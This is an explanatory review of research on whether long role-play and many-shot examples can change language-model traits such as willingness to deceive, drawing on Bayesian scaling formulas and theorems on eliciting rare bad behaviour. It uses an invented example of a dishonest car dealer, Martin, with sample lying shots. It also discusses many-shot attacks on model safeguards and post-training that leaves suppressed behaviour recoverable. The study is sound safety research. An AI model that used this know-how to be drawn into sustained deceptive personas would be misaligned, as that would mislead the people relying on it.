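# Whether long role-play and many examples change language model traits that short persona prompts leave fixed

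## What is compared: short persona prompts, many examples and long role-play

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text continues. The same model can answer as a tax adviser, a pirate or a worried parent, depending on what the user asks for. Some of its tendencies change as soon as a prompt names a new character. Others hardly change, and several researchers have taken this stability as a sign that those tendencies belong to the model itself rather than to any character it plays. Much of the evidence for this view comes from prompts that describe a character in a few lines. It is an open question whether the stable tendencies also persist through hundreds of worked examples, a full invented biography or a role-play lasting several hours.

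### How a model with fixed weights takes on a character

The core of the program is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The network takes in all the text so far, called the context, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents and the network's own earlier replies. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Because the weights are the same in every conversation, any difference in behaviour between two conversations must come from the context or from the random choice of tokens.

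In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the network learns to continue books, news articles, forum threads and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires some model of the people in the text. For example, continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires an idea of how he talks. A network fresh from pre-training, called a "base model", has no settled character of its own, but context alone can give it one. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the base model continued in the same manner.

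Post-training, the later stage, builds that manner into the weights. Developers reward helpful and accurate replies in the assistant's role and discourage harmful ones. The result is a default persona, the assistant character that a model shows when nobody assigns another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe the models they studied as able to represent a great variety of characters but typically falling back on the Assistant. A persona prompt is a short instruction, from a sentence to a paragraph long, that asks the model to play a different character.

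Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour comes from the character it plays and how much from the underlying network. One view is that the network only simulates, and every preference belongs to the character. The opposite view is that the network has its own aims, which show through any character. In a relevant experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip, with heads for a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and tails for a harmful one, and had the model finish the message. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, whereas its base model typically gave the two nearly equal chances. So a preference instilled by post-training also appeared when the model was writing the user's words. They do not think such observations settle much, and the network may simply have learned what sort of conversation usually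 precedes an Assistant's reply.

### From an unmoved trait to a trait of the network

A more common way to tell whether a trait comes from the persona or the network is to vary the persona. A trait is a tendency to answer or act in a certain way across many questions. Researchers measure it with a stated test, then assign the model a range of personas and measure it again. If the trait changes with the persona, they attribute it to the persona. If it stays the same within a stated margin, which is what "persona invariance" means here, they attribute it to the network, since the network is the one thing all the runs had in common. Attributing a trait to the network in this sense means predicting that it will appear whichever persona the model is given.

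In *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models from that year two psychological questionnaires, one on moral foundations and one on personal values, and had each model answer every question as 200 different people. A template generated these people from demographic facts. One was a well-paid, semi-skilled Black Protestant man who was born in Romania in 1981 and lived in Uruguay. On average, a model chose the same one of six options for a question about 60 per cent of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose "strongly agree" over 90 per cent of the time when asked whether hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Lee and colleagues concluded that a model's overall value orientation looks like "a fixed feature of the LLM". The abstract of the later published version, *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*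 (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2026), still refers to strong internal preferences.

They drew three separate sets of 200 personas and found correlations of about 0.99 between a model's results on the three sets. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because averages over large random samples from one population will agree closely even if each persona changes the answers a good deal, just as three large polls of a divided country can agree. The concentration of answers on one option is better evidence.

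Newer work finds that the underlying model affects behaviour as well as questionnaire answers. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network and rotated several models through the same personas, each made of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts. When four models were used, the model accounted for 31.7 per cent of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts drew, and the persona for 5.6 per cent. This result concerns popularity and style, though, and is only weak evidence about values.

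### Were the personas strong enough?

The personas may have been too weak to change any trait, which would undermine the inference. A trait that stays the same is informative only when the persona calls for something different. Nothing in the description of the worker in Uruguay suggests that he would be indifferent to a suffering animal, so a model that played him perfectly might well give the same answer as the default Assistant.

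*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that condition fails. Six models played characters from 40 stories, and the study compared 3,846 consequential choices with what the same model did in the same situation without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. The persona changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. Where the default and the persona differed, the default tended to be more cautious, which supports the idea of a tendency in the network. But when a persona called for a transgression such as force, theft or deception, the characters committed it about four times in five under five of the six models.

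A model can also fail to adopt a role at all. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of how models flatten the differences between personas, reports that one model refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability. It also reports cases in which a model rejected a persona as contradictory, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. In such cases, an unchanged score doesn't show how the role would have affected the model's traits.

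Percentages can also hide a persona's effect when the behaviour is rare. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures that effect as a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. If a persona adds 1.7 to the log-odds of deceiving a customer, a model that began at 50 per cent ends at about 85, while a model that began at 0.1 per cent ends at about 0.5. An experimenter who asks the second model a hundred questions will probably see no deception before or after, and could mistake this for persona invariance even though the persona changed the log-odds equally in both models.

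The inference applies only to some traits, because many others do change. Harm avoidance and fairness are the usual candidates for traits that stay fixed. Before testing 57 personal attributes on small open models, Zhou and colleagues remark that changing the persona easily changes a model's answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) also treat it as established that assigned personas shift values and behaviour. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues found that the order in which models rank values is unstable under different prompting strategies. Even Lee and colleagues found that only about half the answers endorsed teaching children respect for authority, and they allow that persona details can shift the less firmly held values.

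### Three ways to go beyond a persona prompt

One trait to compare is the willingness to deceive for gain. A model playing Martin, a used-car dealer, could be tested on how he answers a buyer who asks whether a car has ever been in a crash, when it has. A short persona prompt might read, "You are Martin, a car dealer who cares only about profit." A longer context can add more examples, a fuller character or setting, or more turns of conversation.

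More examples would look like this:

> The gearbox whines. What does Martin tell the buyer? He says they all do.
> The car has done 140,000 miles. What mileage does the advert list? It lists 80,000.
> The brakes failed last week. What does Martin tell the buyer? He says they are new.

Each question with its answer is a shot, and a context with dozens to hundreds of shots is a many-shot context. The model has to infer Martin's character from what he does, since nothing here describes it. The base model picked up helpfulness in much the same way, from fourteen sample conversations.

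A fuller character or setting works by description:

> Martin was nineteen when his father's partner lied about the books and took the garage. He learned from it that honest men go under. On Harrow Street the inspector drinks with the dealers, nobody has ever got a refund, and the rent is due on Friday.

*Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of AI agents making clinical decisions in groups, cites an earlier finding that the narrative framing of a task explains several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona does. Its review of earlier research adds that the persona effects that carry over from one story to another come from descriptions whose words map onto actions. By that standard, "tells buyers the brakes are new" is a better instruction than the vaguer "cares only about profit".

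In a longer role-play, the user plays one customer after another. In the third exchange, Martin keeps quiet about some rust. By the twentieth, he has invented a previous owner, an elderly lady who drove only to church, and the buyer's brother is back with questions about her. The model itself wrote half of this context. If Martin lies in his early replies, his later replies have those lies to be consistent with. The context will instead contain more and more candid replies if he is candid and apologetic, like the default persona.

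*Stick to your Role!* (2024) used a simple version of this design: the model receives a persona, discusses a topic with a second copy of itself, and then fills in a values questionnaire. *PoliticsBench*, which leads eight models through twenty evolving political scenarios, reports that commitment to a stance rose by about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 5 between the opening stage and the stage where the model had to decide. The additional turns may have caused this rise, but the later stages also required firmer commitments, which could explain it instead.

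In all three cases the stronger context is usually the longer one, but length is a poor measure of strength. The strength of a prompt is the amount of evidence it supplies for a behaviour. Three shots in which Martin lies about brakes are stronger evidence that he is dishonest than two hundred in which he quotes the correct price of tyres, because an honest dealer would quote the same prices. A line is evidence for a behaviour to the extent that a person who behaves that way is more likely to say it than a person who does not, and a Bayesian account of context makes this exact.

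Irrelevant text can also change the values a model expresses. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) found that the values ChatGPT expressed changed after it read Wikipedia paragraphs about different kinds of music, and that switching from jazz to gospel could produce a large shift. An experiment that finds a change in a trait after 10,000 words of role-play therefore needs a comparison with 10,000 words of other text.

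The same text can also affect some models more strongly than others. *Personascope*, a work in progress that measures how deeply models adopt a persona, finds that Claude adopts "Voldemort" only shallowly when the persona is in the ordinary context, while GPT-4.1 adopts it deeply when it is in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

### The measuring instruments

Any claim that a trait moved or stayed put rests on a test, and the common tests fail in different ways.

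The yes/no persona statement is the quickest measure to score. The model reads a sentence such as "I would mislead someone if it made me richer" and answers whether it would say that. Ethan Perez and colleagues published large collections of these statements in 2022. Thousands of them can be scored in minutes, and the probability of "yes" converts directly into log-odds. However, a bias towards "yes" or "no" can be mistaken for a moral stance. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, traces this bias in moral judgments to the order of the answers and the phrasing of the question. A careful experimenter reverses both and checks that the result holds.

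Big Five questionnaires come from human psychology and score openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism from ratings of statements about oneself. Their weakness is that they record self-description, which a prompt can change very easily. *More Than Just Style* (2026), which used a different personality scheme, reports that one model's score for preferring feeling over thinking was 63.0 without steering. The score rose above 80 when researchers steered the model one way and fell below 40 when they steered it the other, whether by prompting or by training.

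A persona can change how a model describes itself more than how it behaves, so a model may call its character a liar more readily than it lies when playing that character. *Consistent but Biased* cites studies that compared self-reports with behaviour on each trait and found that the two differed. *Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar gap after giving models personas with varying degrees of attention-deficit symptoms. Under one style of prompt, the high-intensity personas averaged 30.1 on a symptom scale when they rated themselves and 20.7 when an observer rated them.

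Tests that make a model choose an action come closer to measuring its behavior. The model has to sell the car or lose the sale, for example, or pick between two outcomes. But the task in which the choice appears can change the result even without a persona. Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million such decisions from five models and varied only the task, so that the same choice came up while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. If a role-play changes both the persona and the task, we cannot tell from a choice test which one affected the result.

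For long open-ended replies, researchers usually have another model do the rating. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model rate each action on a five-label scale from "yield" to "cross", where "cross" covers force, threats, coercion, theft and deception. A judge model can rate thousands of pages, more than a human team would read. But it is also a language model with a default persona, and it may mistake ordinary sales talk for deceit or miss a lie that depends on something said forty turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues hid from the judge whether each action came from the run with or without the persona, and calibrated its ratings against human annotators.

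## Theory: why more context should eventually move a trait

A context can be evidence about who is speaking. One lie might be out of character for Martin, the used-car dealer, but after he has told a hundred, his next answer is unlikely to be honest. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to predict how many examples it takes to change a trait. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derive a simple version of that prediction for language models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

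### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Take two hypotheses about Martin: he is a liar, or he is honest. The odds of the first are its probability divided by the probability of the second, so a 2 per cent chance that he is a liar means odds of 1 to 49. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the examples = odds before the examples × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the examples are if Martin is a liar than if he is honest. Two hundred correct tyre prices have a ratio of about 1, but three lies about brakes have a much higher one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, so the new log-odds are the old log-odds, b, plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a behaviour that the model rarely shows by default, b is negative.

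To work out the second term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-probability each time a shot contradicts it. If Martin lies in all N shots, the honest hypothesis loses that amount N times and the liar hypothesis loses nothing, so the evidence that he is a liar would grow in proportion to N.

Earlier many-shot experiments had found diminishing returns, however, so the formula also includes a discount. The nth shot counts for A/n^α, where A is the weight of the first shot and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the fourth shot counts half as much as the first and the hundredth a tenth as much. Adding up the contributions of shots 1 to N gives approximately A/(1−α) × N^(1−α). Writing γ for the constant A/(1−α) gives the result:

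log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, γ is the weight of the evidence and α is the discount on later shots. The last assumption is that the model's probability of lying equals the probability of the liar hypothesis, which is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log-odds. Plotted against N^(1−α), this probability follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off near 100 per cent. The formula closely fits the average answers of several small open models to yes/no persona statements.

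The power-law discount on later shots is used because it matches what models do. It does not follow from Bayes' rule, since a reasoner who treated the shots as independent evidence would give the hundredth as much weight as the first. A discount is plausible, though, because a tenth lie about brakes reveals little that the first nine did not. The claim that more context *eventually* moves a trait therefore rests on a measured exponent as well as on Bayes' rule. If α were greater than 1, the contributions of all possible shots would add up to a finite total, and no number of them would overcome a sufficiently low b.

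### How many examples it takes

The crossover point, N*, is the number of shots at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default one. At that point the probability is 50 per cent and the log-odds are zero. Setting b + γN^(1−α) to zero gives N^(1−α) = −b/γ, and therefore

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In an invented example with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are b plus the square root of the number of shots. One model starts at b = −4, and another, more reluctant to lie, starts at b = −8.

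| Shots | Probability of lying, b = −4 | Probability of lying, b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An experimenter who stopped at 16 shots would probably report that the first model's honesty had changed and the second model's was fixed, even though the log-odds had risen by exactly 4 in both. The second model's log-odds started twice as far from zero, which quadrupled the crossover point from 16 shots to 64. The discount has an even larger effect, since raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 would move the two crossover points to 256 and 4,096 shots.

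A null result at N shots therefore shows only that N is well below N*, which could be a hundred or a hundred million. The behaviour may have failed to appear because its starting log-odds are very low, or because γ is close to zero and the examples barely affect this model. The trait is effectively independent of the examples only in the second case, and percentages from a short test cannot distinguish the two.

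Measuring whether the log-odds rise across several values of N can separate them. Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model instead of counting sampled answers. That method can detect a rise in probability from 0.03 to 0.25 per cent.

A persona prompt is also evidence, and since the formula has no separate term for it, it fits most naturally in b. If "You are Martin, a car dealer who cares only about profit" adds 3 to the more reluctant model's log-odds of lying, the chance of a lie rises from 0.03 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and most tests would record no effect. But the crossover point falls from 64 shots to 25, so a persona prompt that seems to do nothing may considerably reduce the number of examples needed to reach it.

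### A theorem about rare behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues assume a particular curve and fit it to data. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) makes an earlier, more general argument that doesn't assume that curve. According to its abstract, if a model has any finite probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length.

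They give every sentence a score between −1 for very bad behaviour and +1 for very good, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Let w be the share of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by the ratio of the prompt's probability under that source to its probability under the well-behaved one. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the ill-behaved source, each sentence adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of that ratio. This is the earlier sum without a discount, where w sets the starting point and β is the weight of evidence.

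The theorem says that, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt of about

(1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score is within ε of the ill-behaved source's own. Because w enters through a logarithm, rarity offers little protection. Training that made the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer would add only 6.9 to the sum in brackets, or about one and a half sentences if β is 5.

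How much this proves about real models depends on the assumptions. The mixture is a weak assumption by itself, since any distribution of text can be split into parts, for instance by the kind of website each part resembles. But the definition behind the theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to score below zero on average after *every* possible prompt, which rules out a part that usually lies but becomes honest after a moving appeal.

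That requirement makes the theorem narrower than the abstract suggests. A model might lie in one sentence out of a thousand, at random, whatever it has just read. Lying then has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more frequent, because no component of the mixture lies persistently. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given trait in a real network resembles these random lies or a rare but persistent character. Wolf and colleagues found that text showing good and bad versions of a behaviour forms separate clusters inside models of the Llama family, which fits the idea of distinct components. They leave properly investigating such mixtures in real models to future work.

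The theorem also requires the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. After a hundred ill-behaved sentences, the well-behaved source must still be clearly worse at predicting the next one. If it learned from its context, it would assign a higher probability to bad behaviour, and the gap would shrink. Wolf and colleagues show that a gap that shrinks as a power law can be enough, but the point about α applies here too, because the total evidence is bounded if the gap shrinks too fast.

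Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they measured the gap between two stand-ins: a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had trained to behave badly on a test of agreeableness, and the ordinary chat model. The gap stayed at about 20 or above. In another experiment, the ordinary chat model stood for the whole mixture, and its distance from the badly behaved copy fell towards zero as the prompt grew. Because the same model represented one component in the first experiment and the whole mixture in the second, neither result directly measures a component. The gap also reflects every difference between the two sources, including style and layout, so a large value need not mean that they differ greatly in the trait of interest.

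The theorem gives a length, but not one an experimenter can use for an arbitrary trait. For the behaviours they tried, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, which would put the turning point between one and six sentences. They estimated three sentences for agreeableness, close to what they observed. But the sentences in their prompts came from a model trained to produce the unwanted behaviour, and an ordinary role-play might supply much weaker evidence. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't establish that Martin would keep up a lie for a whole afternoon.

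If w is zero, the required length is infinite and the theorem does not apply. This could happen even though a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, because the model may lack a source that produces the behaviour consistently. Someone who claims that a trait is independent of context could therefore claim that w is zero for the opposite trait, and the theorem would not refute them.

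### When the model's replies count against the role

Another theorem by Wolf and colleagues covers conversations, where the model's own replies are part of the evidence. If a user asks for a racist remark and the model refuses, the refusal makes further refusals more likely. To guarantee a change, the user must add text roughly in proportion to what the model has written. Wolf and colleagues' estimates imply that the user needs about one and a half to three sentences of bad behaviour for every sentence of the model's good behaviour. The theorem needs stricter assumptions than the single-prompt version.

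The counting rule in Bigelow and colleagues' derivation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Martin lies in 48 of 64 exchanges and is candid in the other 16. The candid answers cancel 16 of the lies, leaving a balance of 32. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the discount divides this by 8, so the log-odds rise by 4 instead of 8. The more reluctant model would then lie less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if Martin had lied in all 64 exchanges. The formula was tested only with shots that all showed the same persona, so this is a rough estimate of how much candid replies can weaken a long role-play.

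### What prompting cannot do

The same Bayesian reasoning implies a limit, because evidence shifts probability among hypotheses a learner already has and can't create new ones. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat prompting as supplying evidence to a Bayesian predictor. They conclude that for some tasks even the best possible prompt fails and only changing the weights works. A context can therefore bring out a character, such as a liar, only if the network has already learned to model it.

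Other limits come from the way the network processes text. Prefix-tuning places trained lists of numbers in front of the input, where a prompt would place words. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, ranks text prompts below these prefixes in expressive power, so a text prompt shouldn't be able to do anything a prefix can't. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prefix can only add a bias to the output of an attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens.

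This is because an attention layer computes, for each token, a weighted average of information from that token and the tokens before it. A prefix adds items to this average, which reduces the total weight of the old items but, within a single layer, doesn't change their weights relative to one another. If a task requires the network to compare different parts of the input, the prefix can't change which parts it compares.

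*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes the limit and reports experiments in which prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably, with longer prefixes changing it more. But its equation also describes the original output, scaled down, plus a contribution from the prefix, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In a network with many layers, the altered output of one layer is the input to the next, where the relative shares of attention can change.

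The limit may not matter much for traits. Learning an unfamiliar task may require new connections between parts of the input, but becoming more willing to lie may require only a shift in the model's internal values. Bigelow and colleagues changed their models' answers to persona statements by adding a fixed vector to these values, and the kind of bias that Petrov and colleagues describe is also an addition to internal values. A proof that prompts can only bias a layer would therefore not show that prompts cannot change traits.

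Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove limits for prompts made of ordinary tokens. For any fixed network, a prompt that is short compared with the answer has almost no effect on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens once the answer is long enough. The prompt may strongly affect the opening, but its influence fades as the answer continues. "You are Martin" could change the first page of a story but have little effect on the fiftieth. Another reason a trait might survive a short persona prompt, then, is that the prompt's influence may have faded before the trait came into play.

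When a prompt is very long compared with the answer, the question can have little effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that a network will then give nearly the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. Their theorem covers only answers longer than their questions, so it doesn't apply directly to yes/no tests, but a many-shot experiment could run into a similar problem if the model learned to answer "yes" to everything. In Bigelow and colleagues' materials, half of the statements call for "yes" from the target persona and half for "no", which guards against this problem.

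Yu and colleagues also show that, for some sets of questions, no network with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through prompts of manageable length. This need not conflict with earlier proofs of how much prompting can do, such as the 2025 proof by Qiu and colleagues that a prompt can make a transformer, the standard type of language model network, carry out any computation. That proof uses a transformer built for the purpose, so we can infer little from it about what a prompt can do to one trained on books and websites. Yu and colleagues' results on long and short prompts depend on constants that nobody has worked out for commercial models, so we don't know whether a context of 100,000 tokens counts as long in their sense.

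They also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. This result concerns the hardest cases, and finding a context that makes Martin lie may be easy. But failing to find a context that moves a trait doesn't prove that none exists.

### Does post-training lower the starting point or slow the learning?

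Post-training makes many unwanted behaviours rare. In the formula, it could do this by lowering b while leaving the examples as influential as before, so enough shots would undo its effect. Or it could reduce γ, so that examples of the behaviour have little influence. In either case, a model might pass a test with short persona prompts.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked for the difference first in small networks they trained themselves. The training data came from five artificial random processes, each representing a behaviour. They then trained the networks further on only one process and tested whether examples in the context could bring back the other four. Modest extra training changed the starting probabilities a great deal but changed the networks' knowledge of each process little. Larger networks needed more extra training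 before examples stopped bringing back the suppressed processes.

The results depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a network on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed the networks' knowledge of all five processes, including the preferred one. It also changed the shape of the learning curves, so every formula Arora and colleagues tried fitted them less well as training went on. At least in these small networks, some kinds of post-training change more than the starting point.

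Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained version, Instruct, on harmful requests and three persona tests. The post-trained model began with a lower estimated probability of the unwanted behaviours, but with enough examples the formula's estimate approached its maximum for both models. The researchers conclude that this kind of post-training changes the starting odds and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In the invented example, post-training would be like lowering b from −4 to −8.

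This result comes from one pair of small models. The division into a starting point and a rate of learning also depends on the formula, and formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that post-training might even speed up the learning. They estimated that β, the evidence carried by each ill-behaved sentence, was about five times larger for the post-trained chat model than for a model with only pre-training. They conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so each example counts for more. Suppose post-training moved a model from b = −4 to b = −8 and doubled γ from 1 to 2. After one example, the post-trained model would lie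 about 0.2 per cent of the time and the base model about 5 per cent, but both would reach 50 per cent at 16 examples.

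## Experiments that vary the number of examples

The most direct test of the theory changes only the number of examples in the context and keeps the model, the trait and the questions the same. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test at IBM, reported in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They tried to move six small open models both up and down on each of 32 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism and risk-seeking.

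The researchers used yes/no persona statements published by Ethan Perez and colleagues. They put one or more statements into the system prompt under the line "You abide by the following principles". A list meant to make a model more conscientious might include "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". The model then read a different statement about conscientiousness and answered whether it would say it. The researchers repeated the test with longer lists.

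These lists fall between a persona prompt and a set of shots, because they describe a character without showing it answer any questions. A list for Martin might begin with "I will say anything to close a sale" and continue with similar statements.

### How far one statement moves a model

Miehling and colleagues measure the effect with a steerability index. The scale runs from a model whose answers never fit the trait to one whose answers always do, and the index is the fraction of that scale by which the list moved the model in the intended direction. A value of 0.5 means that the model moved by half the length of the scale, and a negative value means that it moved the wrong way.

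With a single statement, Meta's Llama 3 8B moved upward by 0.22 on average and downward by 0.56. IBM's Granite 7B moved upward by 0.05 and downward by 0.16.

The Llama figures mostly reflect a lack of room to move up, rather than resistance to upward steering. The model's answers already fitted the agreeable side about 98 per cent of the time, so its upward index for agreeableness could hardly be above zero whatever the list contained. The starting values that Miehling and colleagues list for the 32 traits average about 0.75 for Llama 3 8B and 0.68 for Granite 7B. That left Llama about a quarter of the scale to move up, and one statement moved it most of that distance. Granite had about a third of the scale left, but one statement moved it only a sixth of the way. These fractions are rough, since the reported index averages cover four groups of traits and not all 32, but they suggest that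 Granite resisted a single statement and Llama did not.

Open-ended replies also changed. When asked whether it often started arguments, Llama 3 8B first answered that it was a digital assistant without personal interactions. After one statement about ignoring other people's needs, it answered that it loved to "stir the pot".

### When longer lists stop helping

Longer lists of examples generally moved the models further. However, many of the curves flattened early, especially for the more capable models, and some did not rise steadily, most clearly the curve for Microsoft's Phi-3 medium. These results count against the claim that more context always moves a trait further.

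Miehling and colleagues take the early plateaus as a sign that a model is easy to steer. A capable model may work out the kind of character the user wants from a couple of statements, which makes the rest of the list redundant. In the formula from the theory section, this would mean discounting later examples so heavily that a model can level off well short of the end of the scale.

The scoring could also produce a plateau where none exists. For each question, the researchers recorded only whether "yes" or "no" had the higher probability. If a longer list raised the probability of "yes" from 1 per cent to 40 per cent, they would have recorded "no" both times. The log-odds may therefore have still been rising where some of the curves are flat. A curve near the top of the scale may also be flat because the score can't go much higher.

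The curves that fell are harder to explain. Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against many-shot attacks, which use large numbers of examples to weaken a model's safeguards, might also make some models resist a long list of principles. Chance may also have contributed, because each trial drew a new sample of statements and questions.

### From 0 to 128 shots

Bigelow and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, and they put real examples in the prompt. They chose five personas that models rarely show by default. Three make up psychology's "dark triad": psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). The other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning.

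Each shot was a chat exchange in which the user asked whether the model would make a certain statement and the reply was the persona's answer. With 128 shots, the context looked like a conversation in which the model had already answered in character 128 times. The researchers tested 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 shots. At each length, they built 100 random sequences of shots, followed each with a randomly chosen question about the same persona, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer.

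In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages followed the predicted S-shaped curve and levelled off near 100 per cent. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, models of similar size from Alibaba and Google, gave similar curves. The crossover point differed between personas. In Llama 3.1 8B it came latest for narcissism, perhaps because the narcissistic statements were weaker evidence of the persona.

The steep part of the curve also begins sooner in some models than in others, and a short test is more likely to miss it in models where it begins late. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more.

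The choice of personas limits what we can conclude about fixed traits. Bigelow and colleagues picked sets of questions on which they expected the models to get close to 100 per cent within 128 shots, so a trait that 128 shots could not change would have been unsuitable. The experiment therefore shows how a trait changes when examples can change it, but we can't use it to estimate how many traits examples leave fixed.

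### How well the formula predicts the curves

Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal values. They tested 29 sizes of the vector, or steering strengths, at each of 25 context lengths, which gave 725 averages for each model and persona. They fitted the formula to the averages for most of the steering strengths and used it to predict the averages for the rest.

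The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

These numbers are weaker evidence about longer contexts than they seem. Every fit included data from all 25 context lengths, so the test was whether the formula could predict results at a steering strength left out of the fit. It did not test whether the formula could predict results at the hundredth shot from the first ten. Many of the probabilities were also close to 0 or 100 per cent, and any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place will correlate well with such data.

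Arora and colleagues tried the harder task on the small networks they had trained on artificial data. They fitted four formulas to the first 5 per cent of each curve and predicted the rest. Their Bayesian formula, which differs from Bigelow and colleagues' version, had a typical error of about 5 per cent of the average probability, compared with between 6 and 11 per cent for the other three. So the beginning of a curve can be enough to predict the rest fairly well, at least in networks this simple.

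The steering results are also relevant to the suggestion that a persona prompt with no visible effect can still lower the crossover point. Bigelow and colleagues found that a model needed fewer examples to cross over when they steered it towards a persona, and more when they steered it away. The effects of examples and steering added up in log-odds. But the experiment used steering vectors, not persona prompts, so the suggestion remains a conjecture.

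### Is the model copying an answer pattern?

A model could produce the whole S-shaped curve without becoming more narcissistic, because the examples contain answers and the model may only be learning how it is supposed to answer this series of questions.

Bigelow and colleagues' materials contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, but a model could still follow a rule such as "give the opposite of the usual answer". This rule would fit nearly all of the examples, because a psychopath and a polite assistant disagree about most statements in a test of psychopathy. It would also fit nearly all of the new questions, which came from the same collection.

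In the same study, a task with no character in it produced the same kind of S-shaped curve, so such a curve does not show that a model has taken on a trait. The model labelled sentences of financial news "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The researchers had rotated the labels in the examples, so that good news might be labelled "neutral" and bad news "positive". No plausible personality would explain these labels, but the probability of the rotated label still rose with the number of examples, and the formula's predictions correlated with the results at 0.96.

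The model needed many more shots to learn the rotated labels than to answer as one of the personas. If it had been learning an arbitrary rule in both cases, we might have expected similar numbers. The model may already have some concept of a narcissist and only need to match the examples to it, whereas it has to learn the rotated labels from scratch. But the label task also had three possible answers instead of two and used a different kind of text, and either difference could have made it slower to learn.

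A more informative test would ask a question for which the persona and the reversal rule predict different answers. Suppose the context shows Martin lying to buyers 64 times, and then a buyer asks him the way to the station. A dealer who lies for money has no reason to mislead her, but a model that had learned to reverse every true answer would send her the wrong way.

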